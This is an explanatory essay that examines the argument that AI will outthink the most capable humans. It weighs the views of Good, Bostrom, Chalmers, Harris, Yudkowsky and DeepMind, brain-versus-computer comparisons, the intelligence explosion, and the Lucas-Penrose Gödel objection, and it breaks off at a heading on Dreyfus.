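# Could AI outthink the most capable humans? The argument and its assumptions

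## What the claim says

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do work that otherwise requires human thought. People have long disagreed about how far such machines can go. One widely held view is that AI systems will come to foresee the questions that the most creative scientists, mathematicians and other thinkers would ask, and will then ask and answer further questions faster than people can follow. On this view, AI will outthink people, meaning that it will do better than the best humans at intellectual work, including choosing which questions to ask.

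In this claim, to "foresee" a scientist's question means to reach it independently, before she does, and to recognise that it is worth pursuing. This is harder than predicting what she will ask next from her habits, which a friend can often do and a machine might learn to do.

### One discovery, several abilities

In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes was studying what happens to the electrical resistance of a metal near absolute zero. Some physicists expected the resistance to level off, some expected it to fall smoothly to nothing, and Lord Kelvin had thought it would climb again. The problem was open, and any answer would contradict someone's theory. Kamerlingh Onnes used liquid helium, which his laboratory in Leiden had been the first to make, to cool mercury, which he chose because he could distil it to high purity. He found that at about 4.2 degrees above absolute zero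 the resistance vanished over a small fraction of a degree. This raised a better question than the one he had started with, which was why the drop is so abrupt. Physicists didn't find a satisfactory answer until 1957.

Picking a problem, finding an approach, solving the problem and seeing what to ask next are different abilities, and a machine could have some without the others. An automated laboratory could measure mercury more precisely than anyone in Leiden and still contain no information about why the measurement matters. Generating questions is also not enough to count as picking problems. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says a useful scientific question must be unresolved, answerable in principle, connected to existing knowledge, consequential for other beliefs or uses, specific enough to guide work, and important enough to justify the cost.

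An AI system can fail to see what to ask next even when it does the rest well. Agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) can now propose hypotheses and choose experiments in a continuous loop, and a standard rule is to measure next where the leading hypotheses disagree most. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) shows how this rule can go wrong. The starting data had missed a narrow peak. The candidate curves all ran smoothly across the gap and agreed there, so the rule sent measurements elsewhere. In the fifth round, a reading at the peak's edge was off by only 1.6 standard deviations. It took until the ninth round for a measurement inside the peak to be off by 15.7, far too large for chance. Such a rule can also miss an abrupt drop like the one in mercury.

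When a machine contributes to a discovery, then, one has to ask which part it contributed. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), on AI-assisted research in information theory, proposes three grades for the choice of problem:

- F-0: a person supplies the target, and the system looks for a solution.
- F-1: a person supplies a field or a first question, and the system proposes a subproblem or reformulation that materially changes the direction of the research.
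- F-2: the system has only broad guidance about the field, identifies the question itself, and explains why it is new and significant before anyone selects it.

A close variant of a question someone has already posed does not qualify as F-2, and neither does a motivation the system adds afterwards. Much of the celebrated work ranks low by this standard. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI has succeeded mainly on problems that people had stated well, with the constraints fixed beforehand. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) points out that in several of the best-known "AI scientist" systems, people also chose where to look and which results to show.

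### Good, Bostrom and Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the passage in *The Singularity* (2010) and builds on the inference Good drew from it. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a remark collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good gives the machine the advantage in routine calculation and man the advantage in imagination. Because his definition covers all intellectual activities, an ultraintelligent machine would have to surpass people in imagination too.

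"Superintelligence" is now the more common term. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Nick Bostrom used it for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a looser definition, quoted in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), under which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition no longer mentions the best human brains, and "virtually all" leaves room for exceptions. The 2021 paper describes an imaginary superintelligence that beats a human in 17 of 20 domains. If choosing questions were one of the other three, the system would meet the 2014 definition but still not outthink people.

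Chalmers defines "AI" as at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Foreseeing the best thinkers' questions would require something like AI+. Leaving those thinkers permanently behind sounds closer to AI++, though a less intelligent system might manage it. In his argument, Chalmers measures intelligence only by behaviour, so he doesn't first have to settle whether a machine is conscious. That measure also suits the claim discussed here, because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on whether its author is conscious.

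These levels presuppose a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers assumes one at first, then shows how to do without it by using particular capacities instead, such as programming or some form of reasoning. He leaves open how far a gain in one capacity brings a gain in another. The Leiden example raises the same issue, because the definitions don't guarantee that getting better at solving problems means getting better at choosing them.

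Bostrom's 2014 book also distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his wording. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, "but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

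Suppose a machine thought as well as a good physicist of 1911, but a thousand times faster. It would get through the 46 years of thinking between the mercury measurement and the theory of 1957 in about 17 days, if it never had to wait for an experiment, which is a large assumption. A collective system might test every metal at once. A system with superior quality might see an explanation for the mercury curve that no physicist of the time could have reached in practice. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, notes that numbers help only where the work divides into parts. Ten people looking for one fact on the internet will find it only a little sooner than one person, whereas one person working ten times as fast will find it ten times sooner. According to the guide, Bostrom thinks each form is directly suited to different tasks but could eventually bring about the others,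 so in the long run all three could do the same things.

Chalmers, by contrast, does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. The disagreement is about what the word "intelligence" means, but it affects how to read the claim. Speed and numbers alone could make an AI "faster than people can follow", even if a gifted human could have had each of its thoughts. They could produce an AI that "foresees what the most creative would ask" only if creativity is mostly a matter of trying enough ideas.

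### Better than whom?

Chalmers, Good and Bostrom (1998) all compare the machine with the best individual. Bostrom denied that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences, because they are not intellects and in many fields they do worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The comparison with an individual is easier for a machine to win across all tasks than within a single field. Yampolskiy (2020) argued in *Human ≠ AGI* that one agent with all the abilities of that year's machines would on average outperform any person across all possible problems, though "perhaps not humanity as a whole". Much of that advantage would come from breadth, since no person translates between hundreds of languages. A claim about the most creative minds has to mean the harder comparison, with the best physicist in physics and the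 best composer in music.

A team is a stronger opponent, because its members cover one another's gaps. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) reserves its top level for systems that surpass groups of experts in every family of tasks on a test battery, besides meeting conditions on self-improvement. For each family it computes

m = (q_A − q_H) / σ,

where q_A and q_H are the average quality of the machine's work and the experts' work. The divisor σ is the standard deviation of the task-by-task difference, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The machine passes if m reaches a threshold such as 2. This is a test of whether a lead is real, and it says little about whether the lead is large. Take a lead of one point with a standard deviation of ten: over 100 tasks m is 1 and the machine fails, while over 400 tasks m is 2 and the same machine passes. "Greatly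 exceeds" would need a further condition on the size of the gap.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets an even higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The report uses "AGI", artificial general intelligence, for a system at roughly the level of the median person. On these definitions, the gap between AGI and ASI is far greater than the gap between an average scientist and a great one.

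The experts in that contest can use only technology from 2010. Genewein and colleagues add this restriction because the standard would otherwise rise as people's tools improved. People could even build a superintelligence and then match it by using it. Beating people who have AI tools is a separate claim, and an odd one, since those people may have the system they are competing against. If they do, the system can match them only if they add nothing to its performance. Genewein and colleagues consider a similar definition, in which the system alone performs virtually the same as the system together with a large group of humans. They prefer the comparison with experts limited to 2010 technology, partly because people would still have to direct such a system towards results they find worthwhile.

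The claim has two steps, and each compares AI with a different group. AI must outperform the best individuals in each field to foresee the questions the most creative people would ask. Advancing faster than people can follow is much harder, because the people trying to follow have colleagues, decades to work and AI systems of their own.

### Possible, likely, soon

The weakest form of the claim is that a machine could in principle outthink people, meaning that no law of nature prevents it. A stronger form is that people will eventually build such a machine, and a stronger one still is that they will do so soon. Good made a prediction with a date: he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the timing, but his error is not evidence that such a machine is impossible.

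Chalmers is more cautious. He argues that "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention, human-level AI will arrive "before long", which he allows to mean within centuries, and each later level will follow "soon after", within decades. In 2010 he guessed that there was a better than even chance of human-level AI before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

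Experts can give very different odds that AI will surpass humans soon and that it will do so eventually. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from about 2013, so its numbers are only of historical interest. Respondents assumed that machines had already reached a high, roughly human level, and estimated the chance that machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median estimate was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

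The claim that AI *will* outthink people means that it is likely to do so eventually. This is stronger than saying that AI could do so in principle, but it does not specify a date. The usual argument for the claim has five premises, ranging from the physical nature of thought to the reach of present methods, and it can succeed even if every published forecast is wrong. The phrase "faster than people can follow" also sets no date, because it describes the pace of a system once it exists.

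### How the machines work

A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks. Examples are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Genewein and colleagues exclude both from superintelligence because they are narrow. A narrow system can still be superhuman, meaning better than every human at a stated task under stated conditions, as a pocket calculator is at long division. A general system handles many unrelated tasks. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are the leading examples; they write, translate, program and attempt proofs.

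Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce what people wrote or did. A language model, for example, receives a passage of text and estimates what comes next. The training program compares this estimate with what the writer wrote, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the writer's words more probable. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any text.

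Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it correct answers to copy. The system makes an attempt and receives a score, and the training program makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely in future. Because people only need a way to score answers, the system can find methods that no person has shown it. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning common in games, the system competes against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does.

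Search means examining many possible moves, proofs or designs before choosing one. This is difficult because the number of candidates grows rapidly with each step. With 30 options at each step, there are 900 possible two-step sequences and 810,000 four-step sequences. Practical systems therefore use what they have learned to decide which sequences to examine. Search also lets a system use more computing time to improve its answers after training has ended.

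Reinforcement learning needs a score, and search needs a way to tell good candidates from bad ones, so both work best on checkable tasks, whose answers a person or program can easily and reliably mark right or wrong. Games are checkable because their rules determine who has won. Formal proofs in Lean, a programming language, are checkable because a computer can verify every step. Many of the mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's systems produced in 2026 come with Lean proofs. Verifying a proof doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. Similarly, anyone with liquid helium could check the resistance of mercury measured in Leiden, but no instrument in the laboratory could have shown beforehand that it was the right thing to measure.

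## The case that human ability is no ceiling

Most people who expect AI to outthink the best humans begin with the brain, a physical object that does mathematics and physics and finds new questions to ask. Evolution produced it without planning, in animals that needed to hunt and argue with one another, and it runs on slow parts inside a small skull. The best human minds are therefore the best that one unplanned process has produced so far, and it would be a strange coincidence if nothing better were possible. Engineers can use faster parts, as many as they can pay for, and they can copy whatever works. They have already built machines that beat everyone at chess and Go. They have every reason to continue, and nobody has shown why the improvement should stop at the level of the most capable people.

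Few authors state the whole of this case. As an argument it has five premises:

1. Thinking is a physical process that machines can carry out.
2. Minds are comparable in ability.
3. There is room above the best humans.
4. Improvement does not stop at the human level.
5. What worked in narrow tasks carries over to open-ended thought.

If all five premises are true, AI will outthink people unless something interrupts the work. Premise 1 implies that a thinking machine is possible. Premise 2 defines "better than the best human", and premise 3 is that something could fit that description. Premise 4 is a forecast, since abilities well beyond ours might be possible but never achieved. The argument needs premise 5 because machines have most clearly beaten people at tasks whose results can be checked, while the claim that AI will outthink people also covers choosing which questions to pursue.

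The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris gave the popular version of this argument in his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* Chalmers gave a more careful philosophical version. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), adopted a version as a working assumption. The three versions differ in their stated premises.

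| Premise | Harris | Chalmers | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Thinking is physical | States it | Argues for it | Take it for granted |
| 2. Minds are comparable | Takes it for granted | States it, then shows how to manage with particular capacities | Compare machines with people one task at a time |
| 3. Room above us | States it | Argues that a limit close to us is unlikely | Cite tasks where machines already beat everyone |
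| 4. Improvement continues | States that people will keep trying | Argues for it | State it |
| 5. Carry-over to open-ended thought | Takes it for granted | Leaves it open | Cite a trend towards general systems |

### Harris's three assumptions

Harris says that anyone who doubts superintelligent AI must reject one of three assumptions. The first is that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. He thinks this is hardly an assumption, since narrow machines already beat people at some tasks and the brain shows that matter can produce general intelligence, the ability to think flexibly in many fields. The second is that people will keep improving their machines. He argues that intelligence is too valuable to give up, and that only something like the destruction of civilisation could end the work for good. The third is that humans do not stand on a peak of intelligence,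 "or anywhere near it, likely". In *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, Davey (2016) drops the "likely" and presents superintelligent AI as inevitable if one accepts all three assumptions.

All three assumptions can be true while the conclusion is false, so the conclusion isn't inevitable. Suppose that intelligence is information processing, that engineers improve their machines every year, and that intellects far beyond any human's are physically possible. Suppose also that every improvement goes into tasks with a score. Chess programs, protein predictors and theorem provers get better without end, but none of them ever picks a problem that a good physicist would have wanted to work on. In that world people remain better at choosing questions. Harris needs premise 5 to rule it out. He overlooks this gap when he infers that general intelligence must eventually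 follow if people keep building systems that behave more and more intelligently. He could reply that people want general intelligence and will work on that as well, which is true, but then the second assumption covers only their effort, not their success.

He also needs premise 2. To illustrate the third assumption, Harris imagines a line with a chicken at the bottom, "you and me" further up, and the mathematician John von Neumann above us, and supposes that the line continues past von Neumann. If abilities don't fall on a line, it may be neither true nor false that a machine is smarter than he was. For example, the machine might find proofs that he could not but be a poor judge of which theorems matter. The claim that AI will outthink people doesn't require a single line if we can say who is better at each kind of intellectual work. But that still assumes such comparisons are possible, which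 critics dispute.

Harris also holds that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because any progress will eventually take machines past the best humans. This is mathematically wrong. If each year's gain is half the previous year's, progress never stops, but the total gain never exceeds twice the first year's, so machines could improve forever and stay below the best humans.

Harris's earlier and shorter version, in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), requires even less, only that we continue to produce better computers. Chalmers had already given a reason for doubt in 2010, when he judged that the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Faster computers have since helped a great deal because learning methods can make use of them, but that depends on the methods and doesn't follow from any of Harris's three assumptions.

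### Chalmers on reaching the human level

Chalmers's equivalence premise is that there will be human-level AI, and his extension premise is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow. He gives two arguments for the equivalence premise.

Chalmers's emulation argument has three steps. The first is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts and their interactions follow laws. The second is that people will be able to emulate this machine, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The third is that a system that behaves like a human is as intelligent as one, since Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. He supports the second step by arguing that physical processes can in principle be simulated as closely as anyone likes, and that biologists' understanding of the body's machinery keeps growing.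 Opponents have to deny one of the steps, and some do, with arguments from Gödel's theorem or from the role of the body in thought. Chalmers thinks the evidence favours a mechanical brain, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. But evolution may have been lucky. Any species that discusses how intelligence arose must itself have become intelligent, however improbable that was, so the fact that it happened once on Earth tells us little about how hard it is. Chalmers mentions this objection, along with the possibility that evolution needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. Evolution does show that producing human-level intelligence took no miracle, as long as evolution itself was mechanical.

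Both arguments are much better at showing that a human-level machine is possible than at showing when it will exist. Chalmers thought most neuroscientists considered the published dates for brain emulation too optimistic. He also conceded that every approach to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult, and that a long series of failed predictions should lower anyone's confidence.

### Extendible methods

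Chalmers argues from human-level AI to something better using the idea of an extendible method, which is one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. If such a method produces human-level AI, people will soon improve the method, and the improved version will produce AI above the human level.

Some ways of making an intelligent being are not extendible, meaning that improving them would not produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one, as Chalmers points out, and brain emulation is another. Correcting the errors in a crude emulation of a physicist might make it a better physicist, but once it matched the original, further accuracy would add nothing. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are extendible. A programmer can nearly always improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers argues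 that if human-level AI is possible, learning or evolution should be able to produce it. Even if emulation came first, it would help people to find an extendible method, because they could run the emulated brains faster, modify them, and learn from them how thinking works.

The argument relies mostly on a definition. If "extendible" means "easy to improve into something more intelligent", then an extendible method leads beyond the human level by definition. It is still an open question whether the method that first reaches that level will be extendible at that point, because a method can improve for decades and then stop improving. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which is on Chalmers's list, but part of their training is imitation learning, and better imitation of people might just produce something more like people. Reinforcement learning has no human example to converge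 on. Whether the two together carry systems past the best humans is an empirical question.

The two halves of Chalmers's case also support each other less than they seem to. An emulation of Kamerlingh Onnes would choose problems as well as he did, because it would reproduce the parts of his brain that chose them, so premise 5 is unnecessary for that machine. But emulation can be extended only by running the same mind faster or in more copies. Machine learning is easier to extend, but the argument doesn't guarantee that the abilities it extends include choosing problems.

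Chalmers supplies the tools to state this worry exactly. Let G be an ability that people know how to raise, such as programming or solving set problems, and let H be an ability they care about, such as question-posing. G "loosely tracks" H within a class of systems if, for every level y of H, there is a level x of G such that

G(a) > x implies H(a) > y

for every system a in the class. In plain words, enough of G always brings as much of H as anyone wants. Premise 5 then becomes the statement that ability in narrow, checkable tasks loosely tracks ability in open-ended thought. It fails if H levels off while G keeps rising.

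He offers two reasons for optimism. First, the relation only has to hold for some class of systems that people can build, so a hundred designs for which it fails would not refute it. Second, G need not lead to H directly if it leads to the ability to build systems that have H. For example, a superb programmer with no feeling for physics might still write a program that picks good problems in physics. The second reason is weaker than it looks for question-posing, because the programmer would need some way to tell that the problems were good.

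### DeepMind's no-human-ceiling assumption

Shah and colleagues assume that AI will keep advancing after machines match the most capable human at a given task. They compare humans and machines task by task, so they don't need a single scale. They support the assumption with three claims.

The first claim is that machines have convincingly reached superhuman performance in several tasks. Examples include chess, where the best programs now have ratings far above any human's, as well as Go, shogi, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and AlphaFold's prediction of protein shapes. These results refute the idea that human ability is a ceiling on every task, but they leave open whether it is a ceiling on tasks with no final score.

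Shah and colleagues next claim that AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman performance should spread to more and more tasks. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess, whereas a language model can do many different tasks. Their leading example of a general system close to expert level was o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 that ranked in the 89th percentile on a set of competitive programming questions; later models have long since passed it. Of the three claims, this one comes closest to premise 5. But the trend they describe was mostly toward competence at more tasks, and a system can be competent at a thousand tasks without surpassing the best specialists at any of them.

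Their remaining claim is that they know of no principled argument that AI would stop improving at the level of the most capable humans. Their main evidence, which they call "somewhat anecdotal", is that they searched for such an argument and didn't find one.

How much an unsuccessful search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a sound argument for a ceiling exists, and let m be the probability that the search would miss it if it did. After the search fails, the probability that the argument exists is

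pm / (pm + 1 − p).

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 30%. If a search would miss a sound argument half the time, finding none lowers the figure to about 18%. If it would miss one nine times in ten, finding none lowers the figure only to 28%. Shah and colleagues don't describe where they looked or whom they asked, so a reader can't estimate m. They do acknowledge that there might be a sound argument they don't know about.

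The argument has a further gap, because a ceiling can exist before anyone has a reason to expect it. In 1911, no theory explained why mercury's electrical resistance dropped abruptly. If AI progress stalled near the level of the best humans, researchers might well notice the stall decades before they could explain it.

The failed search still deserves some weight, because a ceiling at exactly the human level would be strange. General limits on thinking are easy to find. In weather forecasting, for example, small errors in the starting data grow with time, and each further step ahead may require exponentially more measurement, so past some point extra intelligence would bring little benefit. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that such limits exist but replies that nothing about them implies humans are close to reaching them. The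 same reply works against any limit from physics or mathematics, since neither depends on what people happen to be good at. An argument for a ceiling at our level has to connect the machine's limits with ours. The most likely connections are that systems learn from what people have written and that people judge their answers. Neither applies to chess programs that learn by self-play, but either might apply to work in philosophy or to the choice of scientific problems.

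Shah and colleagues add two reasons. Many superhuman systems use methods unlike human thinking, so human limits do not necessarily apply to them. Capability has also risen closely with computing power, which people can continue to increase. The first reason rests on Go, shogi and protein structure, where results can be scored or measured. The second extrapolates from measured trends that could change.

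Shah and colleagues make this assumption in order to plan how to keep advanced AI safe, and planners have good reason to prepare for a serious possibility even when it is far from certain. If they are wrong about the ceiling, they will have prepared for something that never happens. Someone who asserts that AI *will* outthink people needs stronger evidence than they do.

### Neurons and processors

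Comparing the parts of brains and computers gives a more concrete idea of how much room there is above human ability. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints Bostrom's 2014 comparison. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while light, which can carry signals between processors, travels at 300 million metres a second.

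Slow signals also limit a system's size. If a signal must travel between any two parts and back within ten milliseconds, the system can be about 60 centimetres across using nerve fibres, or about 1,500 kilometres across using light. A human brain must also fit in a skull, which holds somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse.

Copying may be AI's most useful advantage. Children don't inherit what their parents learned, so every physicist has to study for years, but anyone with enough hardware can copy a finished program in moments. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of one program combining their memories every hour, though he notes that some kinds of digital mind would lack the shared memory format this requires.

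Harris imagines a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT, running on circuits a million times faster than the brain's. In a week, he says, it would do 20,000 years of human-level work. The arithmetic is right, since a million weeks is a little over 19,000 years, but it assumes that thought speeds up as much as the circuits do. The brain makes up for slow neurons by using vast numbers of them at once. According to Bostrom, nothing it does in under a second can involve much more than a hundred steps in sequence. A computer that had to imitate this parallel activity might need an enormous number of cycles for each human thought. In a separate paper, Sotala points out that nobody knows how much processing power a digital mind would need, and he cites a likely range of 10^18 to 10^25 operations a second for brain emulation. The top of that range is ten million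 times the bottom, so the uncertainty is as large as the whole advantage in firing rate.

Even so, the comparison is good evidence that machines could be faster and more numerous than people, even if it doesn't support the factors Harris gives. Any program that reaches human level at some task can be run on more computers, and usually on faster ones later. If people ever build a machine that thinks as well as a good scientist, they will soon have a great many such machines.

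The comparison of neurons with processors doesn't show that machines could have better thoughts. A mediocre physicist who worked a million times faster might only produce more mediocre physics. More parts don't guarantee better thinking either, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of ours, as Bostrom mentions. He does suggest how hardware might improve the quality of thought. People can hold only four or five items in working memory, and a mind that held thousands might grasp at once a relationship that we have to work out piece by piece. A mind might also have built-in machinery for engineering, as ours has for vision, and find a hard design problem as effortless as recognising a face. These conjectures are plausible, but no number in the comparison supports them. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, treats quality separately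 from speed and copying. It first argues that physics permits geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than we do and copy themselves, and then counts improvements in the quality of thought as a further gain.

### From an ordinary person to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, offers a well-known picture of the room above human intelligence in *My Childhood Role Model*, on the website Read the Sequences. He observes that in everyday life, the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. He draws a longer scale, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, the last two almost touching, and the line continuing far to the right.

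Yudkowsky puts the two men so close together because their brains have the same parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and can differ only in small adjustments. Both men differ far more from a chimpanzee than from each other. Evolution shaped their brains for life on the savanna, and he finds it remarkable that anyone managed to do physics with one. If he is right, an AI as capable as an ordinary person would need only a little more improvement to match Einstein.

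When Yudkowsky showed the picture at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to culture, since he had grown up on science fiction about planet-sized minds, but he conceded that fiction is not evidence. Hofstadter had a point, though, because Yudkowsky measures distance by the design of the brain, and the distance in results is immense. Einstein produced general relativity, which most people could not have produced in any amount of time. Chalmers similarly observes that Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computer science, had a fairly small advantage in ability over an average person, yet that advantage was enough to produce a computer rather than nothing of importance.

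The two measures lead to different forecasts. If a small change in design separates ordinary people from Einstein, then someone who found that change might cross the gap in one step. But engineers train systems whose design is very different from a brain's, and for those systems the step from competent to brilliant might be short or might be the longest of all. The whole picture also depends on the part of the line to the right of Einstein, which Yudkowsky assumes. The anatomy of people and chimpanzees doesn't show how far that part extends.

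### Good's intelligence explosion

The claim that AI will outthink people is separate from Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion, though many discussions combine them. Harris brings in the explosion early in his talk, but he doesn't mention self-improving machines in any of his three assumptions, and his argument would be just as strong if human engineers made every improvement. Shah and colleagues list runaway acceleration and the absence of a human ceiling as separate assumptions. Similarly, Chalmers's first two premises already yield a machine more intelligent than any human, and his third, amplification, takes AI from just above the best human to far above.

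Amplification depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first machine above the human level designs one that is 10% more intelligent, which designs one 10% more intelligent again, and so on. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. Chalmers allows that returns might diminish instead. If each gain is half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the first machine's. There is then no explosion, but the best machine is still more intelligent than the best human.

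The explosion also needs a stronger version of premise 2. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments about catastrophic risk, point out that "proportionate" makes sense only if intelligence can be multiplied. If C is the capacity to design intelligent systems and I is the amount of intelligence available, the proportionality thesis requires

C = a × I

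for some positive constant a. That means levels of intelligence must behave like lengths or weights. They might instead behave like places in a race, where first is ahead of second and it makes no sense to ask how many times ahead. With only an order of that kind, nobody can even state the proportionality thesis. The claim that AI will outthink people needs nothing more than the order.

Bales and colleagues conclude that neither supporters nor critics of the explosion have made a fully convincing case. Someone who agrees with that conclusion can still accept all five premises. An explosion would make it much more likely that AI advances faster than people can follow, but many years of steady improvement by human engineers might have the same effect.

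## The case that human thought does something machines cannot

Premise 1 combines two claims, that thinking is a physical process and that machines can carry it out. Most of its leading critics accept the first claim, or at least don't need to deny it. They argue that the brain does something no computer program could do, or that no engineer could ever get a program to do it.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

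In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems. A formal system consists of starting assumptions and rules of inference, all exact enough for a machine to apply. For any such system S that can prove a moderate amount about whole numbers, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is equivalent to "S cannot prove G". If S proved G, it could also verify that proof, and so prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. So if S is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, it cannot prove G. G is then true, because it is equivalent to "S cannot prove G".

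Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, used the theorem to argue that human minds are not machines:

1. A machine that produces theorems of arithmetic has a fixed stock of operations and assumptions, so its output matches what some formal system S can prove.
2. If S is consistent, the machine cannot produce G.
3. A mathematician who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. She can therefore do something the machine cannot, so her mind is not that machine.
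5. The same reasoning works against every other machine.

An engineer might respond by adding G to the machine's assumptions. That creates a new machine with a new Gödel sentence, and Lucas can repeat his argument against it. Lucas claimed a limited advantage for minds over machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* quotes his later statement that the mind is only "one respect better and therefore different".

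Most critics attack the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove that conditional statement too. The mathematician outdoes the machine only if she also knows that S is consistent. She may have good grounds to believe this of a simple system. But here S is a proposed description of her own reasoning, and Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If she is such a system, she cannot prove that S is consistent.

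The mathematician might also be wrong about her own consistency. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system meant to support all of arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Lucas answered that human contradictions are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that we live on Mars, and nobody reasons like that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two possible replies. A contradiction may lie too deep in someone's beliefs for her to draw conclusions from it, or she may reason by a logic in which a contradiction doesn't prove everything. Lucas's defence also applies to machines. A program that makes errors, checks its work and withdraws what fails is fallible in the same way as a mathematician, and is no longer the tidy theorem-producer of step 1.

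The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different difficulty in 1967. To construct G, someone must know the rules of S in detail, and the rules of a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. In that case people could be machines that will never write down their own Gödel sentences. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help, but if computers help, it is hard to credit the result to the mind alone.

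C. H. Whiteley offered a neat objection in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but nobody would infer that other people have a power of thought that he lacked.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* reprints a summary of his version. Suppose a formal system F captures all of my reasoning. I know that I am sound, meaning that I prove only truths, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove it, so F does not capture all of my reasoning. This version requires more than Lucas's, because knowing that one's reasoning is sound is harder than knowing that it is free of contradiction. Krajewski (2020),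 in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, rejects both versions. He argues that Gödel's theorems alone do not imply that the mind is not a machine, and he presents general theorems that imply Lucas's own arithmetic is inconsistent.

Even a sound version of this argument would not rule out AI. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that the brain is a mechanical system. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build devices that use the same processes.

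The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argues that an ordinary computer could never create a system of a higher computational class, so AI could never become far more intelligent than people. Chalmers replies that computational class is a poor measure of intelligence. If human minds are computers, mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the limit of intelligence within that class.

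### Dreyfus on know-how and relevance

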